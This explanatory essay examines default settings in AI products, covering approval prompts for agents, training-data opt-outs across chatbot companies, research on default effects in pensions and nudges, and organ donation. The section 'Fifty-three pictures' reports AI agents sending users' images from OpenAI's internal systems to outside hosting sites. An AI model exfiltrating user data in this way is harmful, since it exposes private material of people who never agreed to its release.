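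Another problem is approval fatigue, the habit of saying yes without reading. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request a month is harmful. The user sees about 600 requests that month and should approve all but one. Reading each for ten seconds to catch the harmful one would take more than an hour and a half, and most people would probably stop reading by the second week. These numbers are invented, but any agent that is useful and mostly safe will produce a similar pattern, because the better it behaves, the less reason its user has to read the requests.

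Users can also give their approval in advance. In the Windows test version, "Allow Always" sat next to the option of deciding every time, and one click on it ended the questions about folders for that agent. The person most likely to click it is an experienced user who has seen the question often and has a good record so far. An administrator can prevent employees from loosening a rule in this way, but at home the tired user is also the one who sets the rules.

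One of the two main ways companies reduce the number of prompts is sandboxing, which means confining an agent to a space where its mistakes can do little damage. An agent on its own Windows desktop can open and close programs without disturbing the user's session, so it doesn't need to ask about each click. Muse works on a computer that no other user's agent can reach. Sandboxing is most useful for tasks that stay inside the sandbox, such as rearranging a spreadsheet. It would not have helped Robb, because his task was to send messages to strangers.

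The alternative is automatic review, in which software approves routine steps and passes only doubtful ones to the user. Sentinel does this for Muse, and auto mode does it for Claude Code. In the invented example, a reviewer that cut the prompts from 20 a day to two would leave the user with 60 a month, few enough to read. But the user gains only if the harmful request is among those 60. If the reviewer approved it along with the other 540, the user would be worse off than before, with no chance to notice it. The user may not even know that a reviewer is making the decision, as the test of the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" label showed.

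Some protections work without anybody's attention. Muse can sign in with a stored password that it cannot see. When Muse pays through Link, a checkout service, Link creates a card number that works only once, so a dishonest shop does not get the real one. Link also offers free returns and cover for lost items on eligible purchases. A user who approves a bad purchase by reflex therefore loses less and may get the money back. There is no single-use equivalent for the buyer's address, which stays the same after the purchase. Other companies can also set limits. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, though presumably not to protect Muse's users.

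Somebody also has to be available to answer a prompt. Meta advertises that Muse keeps working after people close the app and comes back when it needs approval. If it had asked Robb before accepting the offer and he had been asleep or out, the buyer would have had to wait and might have bought a keyboard from someone else. An agent that always waits loses some of the deals its user wanted it to make, so both the user and the company have a reason to let it ask less often. Muse shows its user a full record of what it has done and plans to do. In a large organisation, reading such a log can be part of somebody's job, but Robb learned what Muse had done from its own message late at night, after the buyer had gone.

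## Which accounts have their conversations used for training

A setting determines whether a company may train its models on an account's conversations. It is on by default for most individuals and off by default for most organisations. A company does not notify people when it uses their conversations for training. Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit examples of text, and language models sometimes memorise parts of those examples, including personal details, and repeat them to other people.

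### What six companies put in their policies

King and colleagues studied documents as they stood in May 2025. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates had nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. For each company, they read the main privacy policy, followed its links, and then opened a new chatbot account to collect whatever a user would see there. This gave them 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. They labelled passages by subject, such as what the company collects and how long it keeps it, using categories drawn mostly from California's consumer privacy law. A second researcher checked each set of labels.

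The evidence was firmer for some companies than for others. OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that they might train on chats and explained how to opt out. Google and Meta also disclosed it, but the researchers write that neither offered a clear way to opt out, although their summary table lists one for Google. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the finding for Amazon rests on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company may review and keep users' conversations to improve its AI models. Anthropic's policy still limited training to chats that people had volunteered, and the researchers added its policy change just before publishing.

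Meta also trained on posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but not on private messages, while Microsoft used data from its Bing search engine and its advertisements. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them. Four of the six companies appeared to train on chats by people under 18, but Google did so only if the teenager opted in.

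King and colleagues found that companies typically leave enterprise customers' data out of training, and they call this a two-tiered system. This finding has less support, since they studied consumer chatbots and the only terms for organisations they quoted were OpenAI's. They also describe the protected tier as paying customers, which is not quite right, because ChatGPT Plus subscribers get the same default setting as free users.

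A privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do. King and colleagues generally read "may use" as "uses" unless a company ruled the practice out. That assumption is reasonable but could overstate how much of the data ends up in a model. King told ABC News (*AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026) that outsiders still can't see what the companies remove from the data or how they clean it.

### Anthropic's pop-up

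Anthropic ended its opt-in rule in the autumn of 2025. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. The new terms covered programmers when they used Claude Code through a personal Pro account, but not when they used it through an employer's Claude for Work account.

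New Claude users chose during sign-up whether Anthropic could train on their conversations. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to decide, a deadline Anthropic had extended from 28 September. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

Claude users eventually had to say whether their chats could be used for training, but the window came with an answer filled in. *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a note from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, describes a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, "Help improve Claude", already set to On. Anyone who pressed Accept without changing the switch agreed to training. The retirement form that Carroll and colleagues studied also required an answer, but new employees had to write it in, which made the choice more active.

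The switch also determined how long Anthropic kept conversations, which was five years for people who allowed training and 30 days for people who refused. Users could not allow training while keeping the 30-day limit. Anthropic said the longer period would support model development and safety work. The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed.

Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Wheeler noted that Anthropic could still process chats from people who opted out if its safety systems flagged the chats or the users reported them through the feedback buttons.

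### The presets, plan by plan

The companies describe these settings in scattered documents, and some of the descriptions are more than a year old. The table's Gemini and Grok entries come from *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), and its Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot entries come from King and colleagues. Microsoft Copilot here means the consumer chatbot, not GitHub's coding assistant.

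| Accounts | Date of the description | Training preset | Way to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | June 2026 | On | A switch in the settings |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | June 2026 | Off | None needed |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | September 2025 | On | A switch in the settings |
| Claude for Work, Government and Education | August 2025 | Exempt from the change | None needed |
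| Gemini, for adults | September 2025 | On | Google's activity controls |
| Meta AI | May 2025 | On | No clear one |
| Muse | December 2026 | On | A setting |
| Microsoft Copilot, for consumers | May 2025 | On | An opt-out |
| Grok, for users of the social network X | September 2025 | On | A switch in X's privacy settings |
| Atlassian's workplace software | September 2026 | On, reportedly | In full only on the enterprise plan, reportedly |

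The older entries may be out of date, especially Meta's. ABC News reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still used conversations for training.

OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* groups Plus and Pro with Free, so the training default depends on the kind of contract, not the price. Two people at home could in principle buy two ChatGPT Business seats for $50 a month and start with training off, while a single person paying for Pro starts with it on.

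Atlassian, which makes project-tracking software for companies, is an exception. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), from The AI Downside, a site devoted to criticism of AI, mentions in passing that Atlassian made training on customers' work the default and reserved the full opt-out for its enterprise plan. If this is right, a small firm on a cheaper plan has less power to refuse than someone with a free ChatGPT account, even though the firm has an administrator and pays for the service under a contract.

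### What the switch leaves alone

ChatGPT users can opt out of training by turning off "Improve the model for everyone". If they later press thumbs up or thumbs down on a response, however, OpenAI can train on the entire conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* in August 2026. For example, a woman who has opted out might ask about a blood test, get a useless answer and press thumbs down, which would make the whole exchange about her health available for training. OpenAI has a reason for this rule, since feedback is little use without the conversation it refers to. But ChatGPT could ask her at that moment whether she wants to share the chat, which would give OpenAI the feedback without surprising her.

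Anthropic's rating buttons work in a similar way. As of June 2026, Anthropic stored rated conversations for up to five years. Mireshghallah and Li had found a ten-year limit in 2025. They also note that when a screen shows two answers and asks which is better, choosing one can hand over the conversation too.

Human reviewers may also read chats. Google keeps the conversations its reviewers have seen for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user clears their Gemini history. It advises people not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Detaching a chat from an account does not always hide the user's identity. King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contract workers for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information in chats. The reporters identified at least one user from what the workers showed them.

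When a ChatGPT user turns training off, OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations, so earlier ones are probably not protected. When a Claude user turns it off, Anthropic also stops using earlier chats in future training, but leaves them in training runs already under way. Neither company can remove a conversation from a model it has already trained.

The training setting matters more when apps are connected, because they bring in text that other people wrote. A friend who emails a ChatGPT user about her divorce, for example, has no setting to control whether that email is used for training. *ChatGPT*, an August 2026 guide from the German technology site Notebookcheck, found that on personal plans OpenAI may train on information from connected services such as Gmail while the user's training setting is on. On Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, it does not do so by default.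 Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services from its training data, but anything the user copies into the chat counts as part of the conversation. OpenAI's Codex has a separate setting for training on a programmer's full coding environment, and turning off the main training setting does not affect it.

A company can keep a user's chats even if the user refuses to let it train on them. In 2025 a court hearing *The New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumers' conversations, including ones they had deleted. That duty ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Mireshghallah and Li write that the order did not cover enterprise customers who had negotiated agreements under which OpenAI stores nothing.

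### Fifty-three pictures

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. It counted 53 cases of an agent posting a ChatGPT user's image to an image-hosting site under an unlisted link. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that the images came from people who had not opted out of training. OpenAI had persuaded the hosting companies to remove most of them and was still trying to get the rest removed.

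*OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that the agents had the pictures because OpenAI uses consumers' data in part of its training, after a process that strips out names, contact details and metadata. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told the reporters that this process can miss things. Pictures are harder to anonymize because removing a photograph's metadata leaves the face. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated.

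Fifty-three is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the risk to any one of them was small. An organisation had almost no exposure to this leak if its administrator kept the default setting, but an individual user had to find a menu and opt out before uploading an image to get the same protection.

Business customers also face risks from agents that the default training setting does not address. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research group that investigated the incidents, told Mills that an agent with access to a company's sensitive information could plausibly reveal some of it while carrying out an employee's instruction.

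### Switches that users found back on

Two weeks before that disclosure, a user on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, reported turning off ChatGPT's training setting, noting when, and later finding it back on. Others described the same thing, one of them after renewing a subscription and updating the app. Several users, notably in the European Union, said theirs had stayed off for months or years.

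The AI Downside, which collected these reports on 11 September, found no evidence that OpenAI was turning the switch on deliberately. An OpenAI employee replied in the discussion that the company takes great care over privacy and goes beyond its legal duties, but did not explain the reports. A fault that appears when an account changes plan could explain some of them, as could faulty memory. A difference between phone and laptop would not explain them if the feature works as OpenAI describes, because OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* confirms that the choice applies to the whole account. Users' recollections can't settle the matter, but OpenAI's records of when each account's setting changed probably could.

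OpenAI users can opt out of training with the switch or with a request through the company's privacy portal, and its documentation confirms that either is enough. A developer had argued that a person who used only the switch might remain in the training data. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that either method works.

ChatGPT Enterprise does not train on a company's conversations by default, so its administrator has less to check than a home user does. If a fault reset every account to its default settings, the company's conversations would still be excluded from training, but home users who had opted out would be contributing data again.

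### Whether better models explain the exemption for businesses

The companies argue that the default benefits everyone. OpenAI says conversations make its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Microsoft argues that varied conversations help Copilot handle regional languages and local references. Anthropic told users that their chats would improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning, and help detect scams and abuse without flagging harmless conversations.

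Business conversations would offer nearly all of the same benefits. A firm's programmers have the kind of sessions that would teach a model to code, and OpenAI evidently values such material, because it invites API customers to share theirs. So the benefits explain why a company would want the data, but not why it asks organisations first and lets individuals find out later.

Companies probably get different training defaults from individuals because they have more bargaining power. A company's lawyers would refuse to sign a contract that let a supplier train on its files, while few people read an app's terms. Confidentiality doesn't fully explain the difference. A law firm's employees have no right to give away its clients' secrets, but a therapist who works alone and pays for ChatGPT Plus holds the same kind of secrets, as does anyone who has connected an inbox. The difference also can't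 be explained as users giving data in exchange for a free service, because Plus and Pro subscribers pay.

Anthropic's safety argument is the strongest of these because training on chats for safety would also protect people who are neither users nor customers, such as the targets of scams. A system that detects abuse also needs training on many innocent chats so that it doesn't flag them. But Anthropic can already use flagged chats from people who refuse, and its switch covers both safety work and general product improvement, so people can't agree to help detect fraud without also agreeing to help improve Claude's coding.

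Anthropic had also become one of the leading American developers while training on consumers' chats only when they volunteered them, so a developer can build a good model without turning training on by default. That default may still make a model better. How much better depends partly on how many people would volunteer if the setting were off by default. Anthropic has used both defaults, so it is unusually well placed to know.

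## Why people keep the setting they are given

Anthropic's pop-up came with the training switch set to On, so the number of people enrolled depended on how many left the switch alone. Researchers have studied this habit for decades, mostly in pensions, insurance and shopping, and usually give three causes. Changing a setting takes effort. People also read the preset as advice from whoever chose it. And they come to treat it as something they already have, so changing it feels like giving something up.

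### One user and three reasons to stay

All three causes can fit a simple model in which a person switches only if the gain outweighs the trouble of switching. Suppose a woman's assistant can send email without asking her. She rates the convenience at 4 and the danger at 9, so turning the feature off would leave her 5 better off. She rates the trouble of finding the right menu and working out what the switch does at 3, so she turns the feature off.

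If the company had put the switch two menus deeper, the effort of finding it might have been 6. She would still gain only 5 by turning the feature off, so she would leave it on.

Even with the switch back in its old place, she might leave the feature on. Perhaps she assumes that a large company would not turn on a dangerous feature by default, and lowers her estimate of the danger from 9 to 6. Turning it off would then gain her only 2, which is less than the effort of 3 it takes. In effect, she has taken the preset as advice. Or perhaps she has used the feature for months and would mind losing it twice as much as she once enjoyed getting it. The convenience then counts as 8 against a danger of 9, so turning it off would gain her only 1, and she leaves it on.

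The company's records would show one account with an unchanged preset in each case, but the remedies differ. If effort is the obstacle, the obvious remedy is a shorter route to the menu, while a plain warning would do more for someone who had mistaken the preset for advice. It is also unclear whether she is worse off for keeping the preset. If the effort of the search really amounts to 6 for her, she is right not to bother. If she trusted the preset, it depends on whether the company chose it for her benefit or its own. Economists disagree about whether giving losses double weight is an error or just reflects how much she would miss the feature.

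The model also assumes that she knows the setting exists. Someone who has never opened the menu makes no comparison and keeps the preset, even if changing it would be easy.

### Pensions and experiments

The best-known evidence comes from retirement plans. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a company that switched to automatic enrolment, under which new employees join the plan unless they refuse. Participation was significantly higher among people who joined the company after the change than among those who had joined before it. Later researchers who cite the study report that employees were 50 percent more likely to take part under automatic enrolment.

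Effort alone could explain why more employees joined the plan once enrollment was automatic. But a substantial share of those enrolled automatically kept both the preset contribution rate and the preset investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the preset as investment advice. A company that picks a starting rate and fund because it needs some starting point may therefore be recommending them without meaning to.

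People who have to sign up often do so eventually. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that among workers hired before automatic enrolment, about 25 percent were in the retirement plan after one month, 55 percent after two, and 80 percent by the twentieth month. Some of the early difference in enrolment between opt-in and opt-out was therefore due to delay.

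Pension records can't separate the causes, because staying in the plan takes no effort, seems recommended and keeps what the employee already has. Experiments can vary one cause at a time. By 2011, researchers had used them to demonstrate the effects of effort and implied advice, but had paid much less attention to the sense of already having something. *Partitioning default effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes three experiments in which this sense was found to play a major role. In the researchers' account, people whose preset includes a feature first ask what they would lose without it, while people whose preset leaves it out first ask why they would need it. Both may then form a sincere preference they did not have before.

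There is older evidence of this. *Default pull*, a paper on how subtle defaults shift preferences, mentions research on people who kept their retirement plan provider when new options appeared, even though most people choosing for the first time preferred the new ones. Habit and the effort of switching probably helped keep existing members where they were. The quality of the old provider doesn't explain it, because newcomers would then have chosen that provider too.

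### Fifty-eight comparisons

The main source for the average effect of defaults is Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), *When and why defaults influence decisions*. They searched for studies that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, and found 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. These ranged from a study with 51 participants to a trial with 41,952 observations among German households and their energy supplier.

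Making an option the preset raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or 0.63 when the analysis allowed for several results coming from the same article. This measure, written d, divides the difference between two groups by the normal variation among individuals, so that studies with different units can be averaged together. In the 38 of 58 data sets that covered yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points. If 40 people in 100 would tick a box to get something, roughly 67 would leave a pre-ticked box ticked.

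The results varied widely. Compared with making people ask for an option, presetting it clearly led more people to take it in 46 sets, had no detectable effect in ten, and led fewer people to take it in two. Chance differences between samples explained only about 2 percent of the variation, so a designer who expects the average effect could easily be far off.

To find out which causes were at work, Jachimowicz and colleagues then had two trained coders read each study and score how much its default would have seemed like advice, taken effort to change, or felt like the status quo. Defaults that seemed like advice had larger effects, and so did those that felt like the status quo, though this second result weakened under a stricter statistical method. The effort needed to switch made no measurable difference.

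Effort may still matter. The coders judged designs from descriptions, without data on what participants thought, and agreed only moderately with each other about effort. The studies also varied effort very little, since most participants could refuse with a tick or a click. Governments and companies vary it much more. Chile, for instance, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

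Other studies did vary effort. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) estimated the effect of making an option inconvenient at 0.67, from five results, and the effect of defaults at 0.58, from 14. With so few results for inconvenience, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.19.

### Nudges, and the studies nobody published

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a technique that changes how a choice is presented without banning any option or changing its cost much. Reminders and clearer labels are others. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 440 results from over 200 publications and reported an average effect size of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had an average effect size of 0.62, the highest of the nine techniques compared. They also estimated that about 15 percent of nudges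 would backfire.

Averages like these can be too high because of publication bias. In a study with 50 participants, a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is large, whether because the true effect is large or by chance. If researchers publish the significant results and not the others, the published average will be higher than the true effect, and small studies will raise it most.

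Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many results are missing, based on which kinds of result seem under-represented and whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For techniques based on giving information, they found strong evidence of no average effect.

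Maier and colleagues did not test defaults separately. Defaults are in a group called "structure", together with changes to the range of options and to the consequences attached to them. The group's average effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided. So the paper's title fits reminders and information better than it fits defaults.

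Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They exempted defaults from the claim in their title, but their only source was the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exemption is no better supported than that analysis.

Jachimowicz and colleagues' check for publication bias had pointed the opposite way. Eight results seemed to be missing, all from the high end, and adding them raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They warned that such tests are unreliable when studies differ as much as theirs did. They guessed that researchers don't bother to report yet another replication of an effect everyone believes in. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, independently suggested that many researchers may never run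 studies of defaults because the answer seems obvious.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn object to averaging the effects of nudges at all. One study in the data of Mertens and colleagues found that people in a cafeteria ate more pasta when the staff served larger portions. Barbara Rolls, who helped run the study, said it involved no nudge, yet it had the largest effect in the data (d = 3.08). Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) explains that this figure is inflated because everyone who finished a plate counted as having eaten the same amount, which reduced the variation in the denominator of d. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

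Replication Index also argues that the corrections by Maier and Szaszi both assume, with no way to check, that true effects are spread evenly on either side of the average. Since 91 percent of the published results are positive, an average near zero would then require many nudges that backfired and were never published. The data would look the same if most nudges had small effects in the intended direction and a few had large ones. Among positive results alone, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 after correction. Any average that leaves out the failures will be positive, but this estimate does show that the successful studies were probably not all flukes.

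DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided this argument by using a set of trials that included the failures. The trials came from two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to government letters, emails and forms. Across 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The median nudge in the journals had 484 people in its treatment group, compared with 10,006 in the government trials, according to the 2020 draft of *RCTs to Scale*.

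Neither average covers defaults. According to their 2020 draft, DellaVigna and Linos left out nudges that changed a default, and the two units had tested just two of these, in a single trial. Institutional constraints mostly prevented the units from trying more. A unit that works for a city can rewrite the letter about a fine, but it can rarely change what happens to people who ignore the letter. An AI company can use a software update to change what happens to everyone who ignores a setting.

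The evidence supports a real effect from defaults, usually larger than that of a reminder, but the average size is very uncertain. The 27-point average may be too high if small successful studies are over-represented, or too low if researchers have stopped publishing studies with obvious results.

### The same employees some years later

A default can change people's initial choices but make much less difference in the long run. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tracked employees' savings in nine American retirement plans. The long-term effect of defaults has become more important as automatic enrolment has spread. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* reports that about 40 percent of American workers in private industry are in plans that use it, and that a 2022 law requires it in most new plans.

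Choi and colleagues estimate that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6 percent of income. Employees often leave the company, sometimes before they are entitled to keep all of the employer's contributions, and many withdraw much of their savings when they go. Some plans also raise employees' contributions automatically over time, but many employees opt out of the increases.

The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports that when firms with automatic enrolment added automatic increases, the estimated gain in saving from the increases was 1.8 percent of income under optimistic assumptions, but 0.3 percent after accounting for what employees actually did. At firms that introduced both at once, the estimate fell from 3.5 percent to 0.8 percent.

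Presets in AI products could lose their effect in similar ways. Users can keep "ask before sending" on but get almost no protection from it because of approval fatigue, or leave Lockdown Mode on but keep unlocking chats. A company that counted accounts with the protective setting on would overstate how much protection people were getting, just as counting plan members overstated how much they would save.

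### What makes a preset stick

People may be more likely to keep a preset when they have weak preferences. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that, across studies, presets had larger effects on consumer choices, such as buying a product, than on environmental ones. They speculated that people may have weaker preferences about products than about the environment. The title of the printer experiment, *Can Indifference Make the World Greener?*, suggests a similar idea.

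*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on self-control, reports that nudges work better when people already wanted the option, and that telling people about a nudge does not change how well it works. If this holds for settings menus, a notice saying that a feature is on by default would do little by itself to make people change it.

People can take a default as advice, so its effect depends partly on whether they trust whoever set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the designer of the choice. Someone who thinks OpenAI wants her chats for its own purposes has more reason to look for the setting that stops OpenAI from training on them than someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a helpful tool. Users who trust the company therefore depend most on it to choose good defaults.

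Defaults can affect high-stakes decisions, even though higher stakes should make people look harder and so weaken a default they keep to avoid effort. Automatic enrolment changed what many people did about retirement saving. That decision was also confusing, and confused people may rely more on the preset. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that the preset's advantage was trivial or absent when people took longer to decide. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, however, reports that it doesn't matter whether people decide automatically or after deliberation. Slow deciders may be people with stronger views, in which case making everyone wait would not have the same effect.

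Jachimowicz and colleagues finished their search in May 2017, years before ChatGPT, so their average is only a rough guide to AI settings. Most experiments put the preset on a form in front of the participant, but AI products often put it in a menu that users have no reason to open, which probably makes them less likely to change it. People are also probably more likely to keep a risky preset than a cautious one. A cautious setting interrupts them, and each interruption reminds them that they could turn it off, while a risky setting normally works smoothly until something goes wrong.

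A company could measure this for its own product by giving new accounts different presets at random and counting who changes them, much as Egebark and Ekström did with printers.

### Choosing a preset for 1,000 users

Suppose a company has to decide whether a feature that lets its assistant act without asking should be on or off by default. In this hypothetical example, 300 of 1,000 users would gain 20 each from having the feature, and the other 700 expect to lose 5 each. Whichever default the company picks, 90 percent of the users it does not suit keep it anyway.

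Suppose 300 of 1,000 users want a feature that is worth 20 units to each of them, the other 700 lose 5 units each when it is on, and 90% of each group keep the preset. If the feature starts on, 630 of the 700 leave it on and lose 3,150 units in total. If it starts off, 270 of the 300 leave it off and miss out on 5,400 units in total. On is the better preset, although most users don't want the feature, because each user who wants it gains four times as much as each of the others loses.

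The assistant can also affect outsiders, who are neither users nor customers, such as someone whose message it forwards to a stranger. Suppose each user with the feature active causes outsiders harm worth 8.

| | Starts on | Starts off |
|---|---|---|
| Users left with the wrong setting | 630 | 270 |
| What they lose | 3,150 | 5,400 |
| Users with the feature active | 930 | 30 |
| Harm to outsiders, at 8 per active user | 7,440 | 240 |
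| Total | 10,590 | 5,640 |

"Off" is now clearly the better default. The better default changes from "on" to "off" when the harm per active user reaches 2.5, because the 900 extra active users under "on" then cause outsiders 2,250 of harm, which equals the advantage "on" had for the users themselves.

The 90 percent is a strong assumption. It means that the preset alone changes the setting on 900 accounts in 1,000, a default effect of 90 percentage points, when the average in the yes-or-no experiments was about 27. If the percentage is the same for both groups, lowering it makes the company's choice matter less but leaves the flip point at 2.5, because the values on each side determine which preset is better. With 27 percent in place of 90, off is still better when the harm is 8, by 1,485 instead of 4,950.

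The percentage who switch may well differ between the groups, since in the simple model someone with 20 to gain is more likely to switch than someone with 5 to gain. Suppose half of the 300 would find the switch and turn the feature on. Users would then lose 3,000 if the feature started off and 3,150 if it started on, so off would be the better default even if the feature did no harm to outsiders.

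The totals also leave out the cost of switching for people who change the setting, but including it can't reverse either result. In the model, nobody switches if the cost is more than they gain, so the total cost is at most 350 for the 70 people who turn the feature off and at most 600 for the 30 who turn it on. Including these costs could move the flip point, but it would stay between about 2.1 and 3.2.

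A single preset is always wrong for some people. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention tailor-made defaults, which vary with what each person probably wants. If the company could tell the two groups apart and switch the feature on only for the 300, no user would have the wrong setting and the harm to outsiders would be 2,400, less than half the total under the cautious preset. Asking every user to choose could come close to that result. If answering were a burden of 2 for each user and everyone answered correctly, the total would be 4,400.

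Role-based access already lets administrators on the larger ChatGPT plans do something like this. To do the same for people at home, a company would have to collect and study their behaviour, then guess from it what each of them wants.

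## Organ donation: registered consent and actual transplants

Organ donation is probably the most famous example of the effect of defaults, and several governments have changed their laws because of it. Under an opt-in law, also called explicit consent, people are donors after death only if they registered. Under an opt-out law, or presumed consent, every adult counts as a donor unless they have objected. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared the two systems using an experiment, national registers, and counts of actual donors.

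### The 2003 study

In the experiment, 161 people online imagined that they had just moved to a new state. Some learned that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and others that residents were donors unless they refused. Both groups could change their status with a click. A third group had no preset and had to choose. In the opt-in group, 42 percent ended up as donors, compared with 82 percent in the opt-out group and 79 percent of those who had to choose. The last two figures were not statistically different, so the opt-in preset seems to have kept people from becoming donors who would have said yes if asked directly.

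Agreeing to donate in a hypothetical scenario has no consequences, and actual registration has gone differently. Kessler and Roth (2014) found in *Don't Take ‘No’ For An Answer* that California's change from an opt-in question to an active choice reduced registrations.

Johnson and Goldstein compared consent in 11 European countries. In the four with opt-in laws, the share of people on record as donors was 4 percent in Denmark, 12 percent in Germany, 17 percent in the United Kingdom and 28 percent in the Netherlands. In the seven with opt-out laws, it was 86 percent in Sweden and at least 98 percent in the other six. Persuasion had done little to close the gap. When the Netherlands set up its register in 1998, the campaign included more than 12 million letters to a population of 15.8 million, and the consent rate did not change. But the opt-in figures count people who had signed up, whereas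 the opt-out figures count everyone who had not objected, including people who had never heard of the register.

Actual donations differed much less than registered consent. Johnson and Goldstein compared the number of deceased donors in each country from 1991 to 2001, allowing for differences in transplant facilities, education and religion. They estimated 16.4 donors a year per million people under opt-out laws and 14.1 under opt-in laws, a difference of 16 percent. Another team, using 1999 data and more countries from Eastern Europe, had estimated the difference at 56 percent. Johnson and Goldstein concluded that changing the default could bring the United States thousands of extra donors a year, each supplying about three transplants. But recorded consent in their data was more than six times as common in the opt-out countries, and they named objecting families and hesitant doctors among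 the possible reasons that donations differed so much less.

### From the register to the operating theatre

Few people die in circumstances that allow donation. In New Zealand, 498 people met the initial criteria in 2025, or 1.3 percent of all deaths, according to Organ Donation New Zealand's *Life changing impact of organ and tissue donation*. Donors generally die in hospital, in one of two ways. After brain death, doctors can continue intensive care to preserve the organs until surgeons retrieve them. After circulatory death, when the heart has stopped, donation is possible only if the patient died quickly enough once treatment ended.

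The *Annual PDA report* (2025) from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, covers 35,467 deaths in the year to March 2025. Some patients appear in both columns of the table.

| Step | After brain death | After circulatory death | Can a consent default change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who met the criteria for referral | 1,883 | 5,503 | No |
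| Share whom hospitals referred to the donation service | 99% | 93% | No |
| Share of families asked who agreed | 69% | 53% | Yes, if the patient left no decision |
| Share of agreed cases that led to a donation | 93% | 73% | No |

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) lists 1,403 deceased donors in the country that year, about one for every 25 deaths in the audit. Doctors rule out many patients on medical grounds before anyone speaks to the family.

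Other rules can stop a donation even when the patient has clearly agreed to it. In Germany, donation is possible only after brain death. *Potential for donation after circulatory death in Germany*, a study of seven university hospitals, estimates that allowing such donations could have raised the hospitals' donor numbers by up to 45 percent, counting only patients with documented consent.

Hospitals can also increase donations with little change in consent. From 2008, the United Kingdom put specialist donation nurses into intensive care units, gave each hospital a lead doctor for donation and removed legal obstacles. By 2013, deceased donations had risen by 50 percent while consent rates had barely changed, according to *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation*. England had an opt-in law throughout.

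### What relatives make of silence

A default therefore works mainly through the conversation with the family. British law now presumes consent, but donation still needs the family's support. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reported that presumed consent applied in 1,092 cases in the year to March 2026 and that families refused in 602 of them (55 percent). When families knew their relative had expressed a wish to donate, almost 90 percent agreed.

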